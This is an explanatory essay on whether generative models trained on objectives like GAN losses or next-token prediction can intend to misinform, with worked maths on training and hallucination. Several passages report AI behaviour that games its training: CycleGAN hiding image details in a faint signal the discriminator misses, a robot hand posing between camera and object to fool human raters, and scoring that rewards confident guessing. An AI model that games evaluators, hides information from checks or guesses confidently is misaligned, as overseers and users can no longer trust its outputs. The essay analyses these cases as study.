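# Whether generative models trained on an objective can intend to misinform

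## What do misinformation, intention and training objective mean?

Generative models are computer systems that learn from a large collection of examples and then produce new text, images, sound or video resembling them. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney. Some of what they produce is false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) lists falsehoods that have already had consequences: invented citations in legal filings, fabricated passages in transcripts of medical conversations, and a wrong answer about airline fares that led to a legal case.

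When a person spreads a falsehood, people usually want to know whether the person meant to. That question is harder to ask about a generative model because it is unclear whose aim it concerns. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to improve a numerical score, and for some models, textbooks describe a good score as success at "fooling" another program. Whether this means that the developers trained the model to deceive, and whether the finished model could mean to mislead anyone, depends largely on what "misinform", "intend" and "objective" mean. People tend to use all three words more loosely than they realize.

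### False content and the aim behind it

Standard usage separates misinformation from disinformation by intent. The European Commission's policy page *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may harm the public. Misinformation is false or misleading content that someone shares without harmful intent, though it can still do harm. For example, a forged quotation that is disinformation when the forger posts it becomes misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on unchanged.

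Which intent matters is less settled. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines disinformation as false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm, and misinformation as false information that someone shares without meaning harm. (A third term, mal-information, covers true information that someone shares to cause harm.) A health official who exaggerates a danger so that more people will get vaccinated means to deceive but not to harm. The exaggeration is misinformation under the Council of Europe's definition, but it seems to fit the Commission's definitions of both misinformation and disinformation. The "or" in the Commission's definition of disinformation also covers a website owner who posts invented stories for advertising money and does not care whether anybody believes them.

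Researchers also disagree about whether misinformation must be unintentional. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche, Heuer and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academics to pick a definition. The most popular, chosen by 43%, was "false and misleading information", which doesn't mention intent. Another 30% chose the same words with "spread unintentionally" added, and including smaller options, about 40% wanted that restriction. That share was 57% among researchers using qualitative methods and 30% among those using quantitative ones. Yet 75% of all respondents agreed that lies are a form of misinformation, so at least one in seven must have held both views. The two are hard to reconcile unless these experts were thinking of lies that other people repeat in good faith.

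The wider usage of "misinformation" is more convenient when a machine produces the falsehood. It covers any false or misleading content, whatever the aim behind it, so checking the content against the facts is enough to identify it. Disinformation is misleading content that someone spreads in order to mislead, although a minority of accounts drop the requirement of intent even for disinformation.

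Generative AI has already made these terms harder to use consistently. *On the same page?* (Weikmann, Wouters, Tulin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 92 academics, fact checkers and journalists about AI, uses the word "disinformation" because, it argues, using generative AI to craft a false narrative is a conscious, intentional act. That is surely true of the person crafting the narrative. Shao writes instead about "hallucinations", plausible falsehoods that an AI tool produces without anyone wanting them. Shao's essay opens by calling hallucinations a distinct form of misinformation but closes by calling them different from misinformation.

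Lying and deceiving are narrower than either term. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying: someone lies when they tell another person something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The lie doesn't have to succeed, and the statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man was.

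On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so a failed attempt is not deception. Deceiving doesn't require a statement, since someone could deceive a watching burglar by packing a suitcase as if for a trip. It can also be done with a true statement. Suppose Mary saw her former boyfriend last night. Asked whether she has seen him this week, she replies truthfully that he has been ill for a fortnight, which suggests that she hasn't. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident, and those who think not use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. That word is useful for describing machines, because saying that a chatbot misled its user leaves open whether it had any beliefs or intentions, whereas saying that it lied implies that it believed one thing and wanted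 the user to believe another.

Intent is often hard to establish even in humans. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), acknowledges that telling intentional from inadvertent deception can be "challenging, if not impossible, in many cases". Nobody doubts that a person who posts a misleading story has aims of some sort, so the difficulty in the human case is finding evidence of what those aims were.

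### Intending, foreseeing and having a function

In the sense that matters for disinformation, a person intends an effect when they act in order to bring it about. *Intention* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three uses of the word: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. A person can do something intentionally without intending it. In an example the entry adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house finds out that the water contains poison and keeps pumping. The entry holds that he intends to pump the water and neither intends nor desires to harm the household, but that he still poisons them intentionally.

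The poisoning is a foreseen side effect. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on criminal law, distinguishes an intended effect, which an agent acts in order to bring about, from a side effect, which the agent expects and might even want but does not act in order to bring about. *Doctrine of Double Effect*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how moral philosophers use the same distinction to compare two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's resolve, and the other bombs a military target knowing that as many civilians will die. A rough test is whether the plan would have failed had the effect not occurred. If every civilian had survived, the first pilot's mission would have failed and the second's would not.

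A company that releases a chatbot knowing that some of its answers will be false seems at first more like the second pilot, because it would be delighted if every answer turned out to be true. Foresight alone is therefore poor evidence of an intention to misinform, though people can still be responsible for side effects they foresaw.

In experiments that the same entry describes, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. People disapprove most of machine falsehoods that ruin a reputation or cheat a customer, so a strong impression that the machine "meant it" may partly reflect how bad the outcome was.

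A thing can have a function without intending anything, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys attempts to explain talk of functions without appealing to minds. One of them, from the philosopher Larry Wright, says roughly that the function of a thing is to do Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Noses also hold up spectacles, but this is an accidental use rather than a function because it isn't why noses exist.

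Some behaviour might exist because it misleads, even though no one intends it to, a possibility that talk of intent tends to hide. Misleading would then be the behaviour's function. One definition of lying in the encyclopedia, from a writer named Smith, covers any behaviour "the function of which is to provide others with false information". Most philosophers would find that far too broad for lying, but a trained model's behaviour might fit it.

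### What training changes

In outline, a generative model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. The input may be a question or, for some image generators, a string of random digits. Different parameters give different outputs for the same input, and training is a search for parameters that give good outputs.

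"Good" has to be something a computer can calculate. Developers therefore write a loss function, a formula that assigns a cost to what the model produces, high for bad output and low for good. A loss function is one form of training objective, the general name for a quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting the parameters. The usual way to lower a loss is gradient descent. For each parameter the computer works out a slope, meaning how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, and then moves the parameter a short way in the downhill direction:

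new value = old value − (step size × slope)

Suppose a toy model has a single parameter *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)². The slope at any point is 2(*w* − 3). At *w* = 5, the loss and the slope are both 4, so a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 4.6 and lowers the loss to 2.56. The slope there is 3.2, so the next step moves *w* to 4.28 and lowers the loss to about 1.64. After enough steps, *w* settles very close to 3. Training a real model works the same way, but with billions of slopes at each step, calculated from a new batch of examples.

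Training adjusts the model's parameters only to lower the loss. If a true output and a false one have the same loss, gradient descent favours neither. If the false one has a lower loss, the parameters will tend to move towards producing it. In this limited sense, an objective can "reward" falsehood even if nobody asked for it.

Training changes a model's parameters, which usually stay fixed once the model is deployed. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the computer combines the words with these parameters to produce a reply. Whether the user believes the reply does not raise or lower any loss, although a company may later collect conversations and use them to train a new version. What the loss rewarded during training may explain why the model behaves as it does, but it does not establish whether the model now has aims or whether they match the loss.

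### Three cases

In **Case A**, someone gets the photograph for a fake social media profile from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks that developers train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training data.

Fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces are well documented. In 2019, Associated Press' *Spy used AI-generated face to connect with targets* exposed "Katie Jones", a nonexistent LinkedIn user whose contacts included a deputy assistant secretary of state and a senior aide to a senator. Experts judged her portrait to be computer-generated. According to DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), operators of inauthentic accounts used GAN faces for purposes ranging from commerce to political propaganda. In *Characteristics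 and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024), Yang, Singh and Menczer collected 1,420 Twitter accounts with such faces. One group of 246 replied to other users with scams that used forged screenshots of Elon Musk's posts. A group of 1,066 reposted messages from a common set of accounts, including Fox News, the US president and a distributor of Japanese animation, but the researchers could not work out why. From a random sample of about 254,000 active users, they estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active users had GAN faces, or about 10,000 accounts active each day.

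None of the accounts in the collection disclosed where its picture came from. But *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) points out that an account with a generated profile image is not necessarily fake. A shy person, for example, may use a generated image under their own name.

**Case B: the invented record.** A user asks a chatbot about a neighbour. The reply gets the neighbour's town and occupation right but falsely says the neighbour was convicted of fraud. The user wanted the truth, and the company that runs the chatbot would have much preferred a true answer too.

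**Case C: the sales assistant.** A shop puts a language model on its website with a single instruction, to sell. A buyer asks whether a jacket is waterproof. The assistant says it is, the buyer pays, and the jacket leaks. The nearest real event in Shao's list is the Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares. That case also involves a company's false statement to a customer about a purchase, but Shao classes it as a hallucination, which would put its origin closer to case B. In case C the falsehood helps the assistant sell, as it was instructed to, so it looks more like a lie. It would matter a good deal whether the model was given the product sheet.

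In each case there are several places to look for an intention to mislead.

| Possible holder | A: the generated face | B: the invented record | C: the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The person who sets up the profile | The person who asks about a neighbour | The buyer who asks about the jacket |
| Developer or deployer | Whoever trained the GAN or put its faces online | The company that built and offers the chatbot | The company that built the model, and the shop that told it to sell |
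| Training process | The adjustment of the generator against the discriminator | The adjustment of the model towards likely text and answers people approve of | The same kind of adjustment, completed before the shop was involved |
| Trained model | A fixed network that turns random numbers into a face | A fixed network that computes the answer | A fixed network that computes a reply from the instruction and the question |
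| Character | None in the generator's output; the user invents "Katie Jones" | The knowledgeable assistant in whose voice the answer comes | The eager salesperson |

The last row refers to a persona because a chatbot's text reads as if somebody were speaking, and that speaker may have aims in the text that nobody involved actually has. Similarly, an actor who speaks a villain's false line is not lying to the audience, although the villain is lying to the other characters. It is disputed whether a chatbot's persona relates to the network as a villain relates to the actor. The comparison is also strained in one respect, since the buyer in case C is a real customer with a leaking jacket rather than a character in a play.

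More than one holder may have the intent, or none may. People can also lie through things that are not people, as in the encyclopedia's example of typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. A shopkeeper who programmed the assistant to call every jacket waterproof would be lying to buyers in much the same way, whether or not the assistant intended anything. But an intention in one row does not imply an intention in the next. The scammer in case A wants strangers to believe a generated face belongs to a real person, but the generator would have been trained in exactly the same way if all its faces had gone to a video-game studio.

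## Is a generator trained to fool another network trained to deceive?

If "fooling" a discriminator is a form of deceiving, then the GAN in case A was trained to deceive, and so was every other GAN, including one that only generates faces for a video game. A popular account of how GANs came about, on the website Neuron Makers, says, "The generator's whole purpose is to lie convincingly." The training procedure is short, so we can go through it step by step to check whether it rewards lying.

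### The game

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a sample such as an image. The discriminator's output for a sample x, written D(x), is a number between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that x came from the training data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and tied both networks to one formula, here with natural logarithms:

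V = average of log D(x) over training samples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated samples

The first term is highest when D outputs 1 for everything from the training data, and the second when it outputs 0 for everything from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, so as costs to make small, the two objectives are:

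discriminator's cost = −V

generator's cost = average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

In each round, the computer draws a batch of training samples and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise V. It then draws a new batch of generated samples and adjusts the generator's parameters slightly to lower V. The generator never receives a training image. It learns only from gradients, calculated through the discriminator, that measure how a small change to each pixel of a generated image would change the discriminator's output.

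Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and D's output for them is close to 0, where log(1 − D) is nearly flat. Developers therefore usually train the generator to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. At D = 0.01 this loss is about a hundred times as steep, and the game keeps the same fixed point.

To find that point, suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator becomes as good as possible. Write p_data(x) for how often a sample x occurs in the data and p_g(x) for how often the generator produces it. The contribution of x to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), and a little calculus shows that this is greatest when

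D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

This is simply the share of x's that come from the data, when half of all samples do. Putting D* back into V gives two terms that each compare one distribution with the sum of both. Comparing it with their average, m = (p_data + p_g)/2, takes a log 2 out of each term and leaves

V = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m)

KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples from p. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it usually changes if you swap p and q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) removes that asymmetry by comparing both distributions to what *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls "a shared intermediate distribution". The JSD is the average of the two KL terms above, so V = −log 4 + 2·JSD. The generator can lower V against the best possible discriminator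 only by bringing its distribution closer to the data's. When the two match, the JSD is zero, V is −log 4 (about −1.39), and D* is 1/2 for every sample.

Suppose the data contain only two kinds of image, 80% *a* and 20% *b*. The table gives the best discriminator and the resulting V for each of four generators.

| Generator produces | D*(a) | D*(b) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a, 50% b | 0.62 | 0.29 | −1.28 |
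| 60% a, 40% b | 0.57 | 0.33 | −1.34 |
| 80% a, 20% b | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 100% a | 0.44 | 1.00 | −1.24 |

Real training need not end in the third row. The proof that it does assumes that the discriminator reaches its best state at every step and that training can adjust the distribution p_g directly. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of two finite networks a little at a time. The last row shows one way this can go wrong. If the discriminator stays fixed at its values in the first row, each *a* adds log(1 − 0.62), or about −0.96, to the generator's loss, and each *b* adds only about −0.34. The generator then minimizes its loss by producing only *a*, which leaves it further from the data than when it started. Once the discriminator adjusts, the slopes point towards *b* instead, and the two networks can keep shifting in response to each other without settling.

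Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, reports that GANs often oscillate in this way and that many generators partly "collapse", for instance by producing several views of the same dog. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, measured this collapse on images of handwritten digits that fall into 1,000 equally common kinds. With the classic loss and two stabilising penalties, the generator produced only 693 kinds, but it produced all 1,000 with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. With only one of the penalties, training broke down early under either loss.

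### Counterfeiter or pupil

The language of deceit comes from the inventors. The abstract of the 2014 paper says the generator is trained to maximise "the probability of D making a mistake", and the paper compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Later that year, Goodfellow's *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) described attempts to "fool the discriminator network into believing its samples are real data". The tutorial says, "The generator is trained to fool the discriminator."

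A few pages later, though, the same tutorial describes the discriminator as more like a teacher who shows a pupil what to correct than an opponent. The discriminator's output amounts to an estimate of the ratio p_data/p_g, which shows where the generator produces too much or too little of something, and the generator's training uses this estimate directly. Goodfellow adds that this cooperative reading has not changed the mathematics.

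The same formulas fit both the counterfeiter and police comparison and the pupil and teacher comparison, so the formulas can't be what makes the generator a counterfeiter. Each comparison is also partly wrong. Police do not tell forgers how to correct every part of a banknote, and teachers do not generally succeed by as much as their pupils fail. The counterfeiter comparison is riskier here because a counterfeiter wants money before printing the first note, so using the metaphor attributes a prior motive to the generator without any argument for it.

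### From fooling to deceiving

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief. Misleading doesn't require intention, but it still requires a false belief, and a discriminator only outputs a number. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, security researcher Heather Roff corrects the usual phrasing when describing how an AI can be deceived into "believing, or to be more accurate, classifying, something incorrectly". This distinction shouldn't be given too much weight, because Roff also counts camouflage and mimicry as deceptive, and most people would agree that a harmless fly had fooled a bird by looking like a wasp without first asking whether the bird has beliefs in the full human sense.

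A better reason for doubt is that the probabilities an ideal discriminator outputs are always correct. In the first row of the table it outputs 0.62 for *a*, and 62% of the *a*'s it receives do come from the data. At the end of the game it outputs 0.5, and half of them do. It can no longer distinguish generated samples from data, but it isn't deceived, just as a person who knows they can't tell two identical coins apart isn't deceived about either one.

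Real discriminators make errors, and training can exploit them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trained small language models to imitate the larger GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that scored how closely an answer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator was frozen, the small model's answers became excessively long after about 300 training steps, reaching up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), and no longer followed GPT-5-Chat's patterns. When the discriminator kept learning, this did not happen over thousands of steps. The frozen discriminator was fooled in something like the ordinary sense, since it gave high scores to answers that did not deserve them. But this was a failure of the method, which normally keeps updating the discriminator partly to prevent it.

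The label "real" is more misleading than "fool". In the game it means "drawn from the training data", which has little to do with truth. If the training data are forged passports, a forged passport counts as real and a genuine one counts as fake. The discriminator in case A never had to judge whether the person in the picture exists, let alone whether her name is Katie Jones.

Taken literally, the GAN training objective is best met by a generator that reproduces the developers' finite collection of photographs in the same proportions. Its outputs would be genuine pictures of real people. That is an odd goal for training in deception, although developers don't want this outcome and GANs rarely reach it.

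The contest between the generator and the discriminator ends when training ends. People who use the generator afterwards normally don't need the discriminator, and the generator receives no gradient when a stranger accepts a friend request from a scammer who uses one of its images. Training does give the generator an ability that is useful to scammers, because an image that a good discriminator can't distinguish from photographs will probably look like a photograph to people too. Training as a portrait painter or make-up artist also gives people skills that are useful to scammers.

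*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, describes a robot hand whose training came much closer to rewarding deception than GAN training does. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the one in which the hand seemed nearer to grasping an object, and training favoured whatever they chose. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it. Three features of this case are absent from the GAN game: the judge was a person, the person's belief was about the world, and the behaviour earned a high score because that belief was false.

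### The same generator without a game

Developers can also aim at the data distribution without any opponent. The most common method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to make the training data as probable as possible according to the model. With the two kinds of image above, a generator that produces a share *q* of *a* has an average log-probability of

0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

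The average log-likelihood is −0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and peaks at −0.50 at *q* = 0.8, so maximum likelihood also ends at 80% *a* and 20% *b*. In general, it minimises KL(p_data ‖ p_g), which, like the JSD, is zero only when the two distributions match.

The argument from equivalent objectives starts with two generators that have exactly the same parameters, one trained as part of a GAN and the other by maximum likelihood. They turn the same random numbers into the same faces, and a scammer could use either. Anyone who says that the first is a deceiver by training must say either that the two differ, although nothing about them is different now, or that the second is a deceiver too. If the second is a deceiver too, then the conclusion doesn't depend on a generator having been trained to "fool" anything, and any training for realism is training in deceit, including the training of models that simulate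 possible futures so that a planner can choose between them.

The overlap can extend to individual training steps. Goodfellow showed that if the generator's loss is changed to −D/(1 − D) and the discriminator is optimal, the average training step is the same as under maximum likelihood. In the first row of the table, this loss is −1.6 for each *a* and −0.4 for each *b*. The generator produces each half of the time, so their weights in the average are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as their frequencies in the data. On average, a procedure that sounds like forgery would therefore change the parameters in the same way as one that sounds like curve fitting. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) also blurs the distinction by building the discriminator out of the generative model itself. This leaves no separate network to fool, and the ideal solution is again the data distribution.

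This equivalence has limits. The same paper by Goodfellow proves that no discriminator can make the standard game's steps match those of maximum likelihood, and *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) concludes that GANs "break with the maximum likelihood paradigm entirely". In *Flow-GAN* (2017), Grover, Dhar and Ermon tested the difference by training one type of generator both ways on a standard set of small colour photographs. Maximum likelihood fitted held-out photographs far better, at 3.54 bits per colour value against 8.53 for a variant of adversarial training (lower is better). But the adversarial generator's images scored higher, at 5.76 against 2.92, on a measure that rewards varied and recognisable pictures.

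The results are weak evidence for the objection that the generator behaves as a trained deceiver would, making pictures that look better but fit the facts worse. The picture scores came from an image classifier rather than from people, and "fit" here means the probability of other photographs, not the accuracy of any claim. The experiment does show that two identical generators with different histories are unlikely to occur in practice, but the argument only requires that they be possible.

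The more serious reply is that history may matter even when nothing else differs. Goodfellow's own metaphor illustrates this, because a perfect counterfeit is physically identical to a genuine banknote and is still a counterfeit. Larry Wright likewise argues that a thing's function depends on why it is there. A moth has mottled wings because birds overlooked its ancestors, and an identical pattern from spilled ink would not be camouflage. Similarly, one might say that the GAN's parameters have their present values because they fooled something, whereas the other generator's do not.

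The banknote example does not quite support this conclusion. A generated face is a fake photograph because no camera took it, and that is equally true of both generators' faces. The moth is a closer parallel, but its colouring spread only because birds made mistakes, and it would have gained nothing against a bird with perfect eyesight. GAN training, in theory, works best when the discriminator makes no mistakes, because only then is the estimated ratio of p_data to p_g correct. According to the tutorial, it therefore does no harm if the discriminator overpowers the generator. So the reply is weaker for GANs than it first appears, though the GAN game cannot settle whether selection in training can ever give a model's behaviour the function of misleading.

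### Hidden details in a map

The word "hide" fits one GAN experiment surprisingly well. CycleGAN is a system that converts images of one kind into another and back. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 passes through the data. One generator, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Steganography is the concealment of a message inside something that looks innocent.

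The training loss has two parts. Two discriminators, one for maps and one for photographs, supply the adversarial part, which is low when the generated images resemble the training images. The other part, the cycle-consistency loss, is the difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)), plus the same difference for maps. F was meant to learn to draw a building where the photograph shows one, which would give G enough information to reconstruct the photograph.

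The reconstructions included details that were not visible in the generated maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the reconstruction reproduced the dots perfectly. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found faint variation in regions that had looked empty. They then added random noise to the maps and measured the average damage to the reconstructions over 50 photographs. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 did nearly as much damage as any larger amount. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail that people rarely notice, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, did little damage. The information about the photograph was therefore mostly in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible map.

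They could also edit the signal. They painted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph and recorded how the generated map changed, then did the same for a tree in a second spot. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction showed both trees.

Chu and colleagues write that CycleGAN learns to "hide" information and to "cheat", but the loss explains the behaviour without those words. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, since maps omit roof colours and individual trees. Suppose two photographs differ only in the dots on a roof, and the size of that difference is *d*. If F turns both into exactly the same map, G can return only one image for the pair. Whichever image it returns, its errors on the two photographs add up to at least *d*, so the average error is at least *d*/2. If the two maps differ by even one brightness level in a grey area, G can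 in principle return a different image for each, and the error can fall to zero.

Gradient descent moves towards a faint signal because it keeps both losses low. A conspicuous mark would work just as well for reconstruction, but it would make the map look unlike the training maps and raise the adversarial loss. Training also changes G's parameters so that its output becomes more sensitive to tiny changes in the map. Chu and colleagues confirmed this by searching for the smallest change to an unrelated map that would make G produce a photograph of their choosing. The required change shrank as training went on.

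The discriminator was arguably fooled, because real maps do not contain the signal and an ideal discriminator would have detected it. People may also be misled if they look at the grey patch and conclude that the dots are gone, but neither loss included human judgments of the maps. The signal is invisible to people only because they tend to miss what the discriminator misses, and it would have been just as useful to G if everyone could see it.

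Dharna and colleagues, who discuss the case as an example of collusion between networks, call the signal a loophole in the training objective. Chu and colleagues suggest closing it by giving the map an extra channel, a spare layer of numbers where F could store the missing details openly. The two explanations predict different results from this change. If the aim were concealment, the extra channel should make no difference, but if the networks merely lack storage, the details should move into it. Chu and colleagues expect the details to move, but they left the experiment for later work.

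### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Few leading image generators are still pure GANs. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how diffusion models replaced them as the dominant method for high-quality images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a noisy image, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Its basic objective is to predict the noise accurately, with no opposing network. GANs have not disappeared, however. Huang and colleagues' simplified GAN beat StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, on a standard collection of faces, with an error score of 2.75 against 3.78.

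Developers now use the adversarial loss mostly in a final stage of training. An early diffusion model needed 1,000 steps per image, and developers now often train a fast copy that needs only one or a few. Copies that learn by averaging tend to produce blurry images, and a discriminator helps restore the detail. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several systems that do this for images and video, and *AAD-1* (2026) calls adversarial training "a leading approach" to one-step generation. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses it for sound. Such a model spends most of its training predicting noise and a short final period "fooling" a discriminator, mainly to make it faster, so it would be strange to say that the final period turned it into a deceiver.

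Discriminators now also supply rewards for robots and language models. *TAD* (2026) trains robot controllers with a reward learned from recordings of another controller. In Ye and colleagues' method for language models, the "real" samples are GPT-5-Chat's answers, including its mistakes, so "real" does not mean "true". *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta, proves that the ideal reward for an answer is, apart from a constant for each question, the logarithm of how often the larger model gives it divided by how often the smaller one does. In the paper's example, the larger model gives the correct answer 80% of the time and the smaller one 20%, so the correct answer scores log 16, or about 2.77, higher than the wrong one. The formula does not take correctness into account, so an invented answer that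 the two models gave at those same rates would have the same advantage.

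## How do the training objectives of language models produce falsehoods?

Developers train most chatbots without a discriminator, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it towards answers that people prefer or that pass a test. Either stage can favour false answers, but for different reasons.

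### Predicting the next word

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). During pretraining the loss for each token is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The loss is 0.69 when a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 when it gives that token a probability of 0.01. Minimizing the average loss over the training text is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, so the model with the lowest possible loss gives each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows in text of that kind.

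Whether a claim is true affects pretraining only through the training documents. If nine in ten documents that discuss whether the colour red enrages bulls say that it does, the model lowers its loss by giving that claim a probability of about 90%, although it is false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this copying of errors as one cause of false output ("garbage in, garbage out"). Its main result is that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every document were accurate.

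"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. To see why, suppose that every birthday in the training documents is correct, and that a model must continue a sentence about the birthday of someone those documents never mention. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, whichever date comes next. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5 when a date comes next. In documents that state birthdays, a date nearly always comes next, so training favours the first model.

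Assigning a probability of 1/365 to each date accurately expresses ignorance of the right one. But a chatbot has to produce text, so it picks one date, and the reader sees a confident answer that is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The general proof turns the language model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

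share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, is the model's calibration error, the difference between the probability it gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual frequency. If δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so ordinary training should make it small. The unknown birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors (E), so V/E is about 0.005. The classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so the formula puts the error rate at 99% or more.

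How often models face such questions depends on how many facts are rare. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that good text predictors should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Their bound uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays do, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday, by contrast, appears in many documents, and large models seldom get it wrong. The bound rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to find many new ones.

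The neighbour's invented conviction in case B could easily have arisen this way. The neighbour may appear in only one training document or none, so the model continues the description with something that often follows in descriptions of people. The objective doesn't reward the false conviction over the truth, and a model that could tell them apart would have a lower loss.

A better model can fix a counting mistake, but reasoning can't produce a birthday that is missing from the training data. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

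The proof also doesn't show that chatbots must produce falsehoods. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise prints "I don't know" never errs, though it predicts text very poorly. Post-training could in principle move a model some way towards that program, and how far depends on what the training rewards. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

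### Marks for guessing

Some post-training uses tasks whose answers can be checked, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The objective then directly rewards being correct, because a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. But "I don't know" usually scores 0 as well, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

When a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Any guess that could be right, even one with a 1% chance, therefore has a higher average score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the 30% guess scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so abstaining is better. The table gives the average score of a guess under several penalties, with "I don't know" always worth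 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Guessing is worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t* if the penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 3 for a threshold of 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question. Some human exams have used a similar approach, including earlier versions of the American SAT. If the threshold is left unstated, harsher penalties favor more cautious models, and developers will not easily agree on how cautious a model should be.

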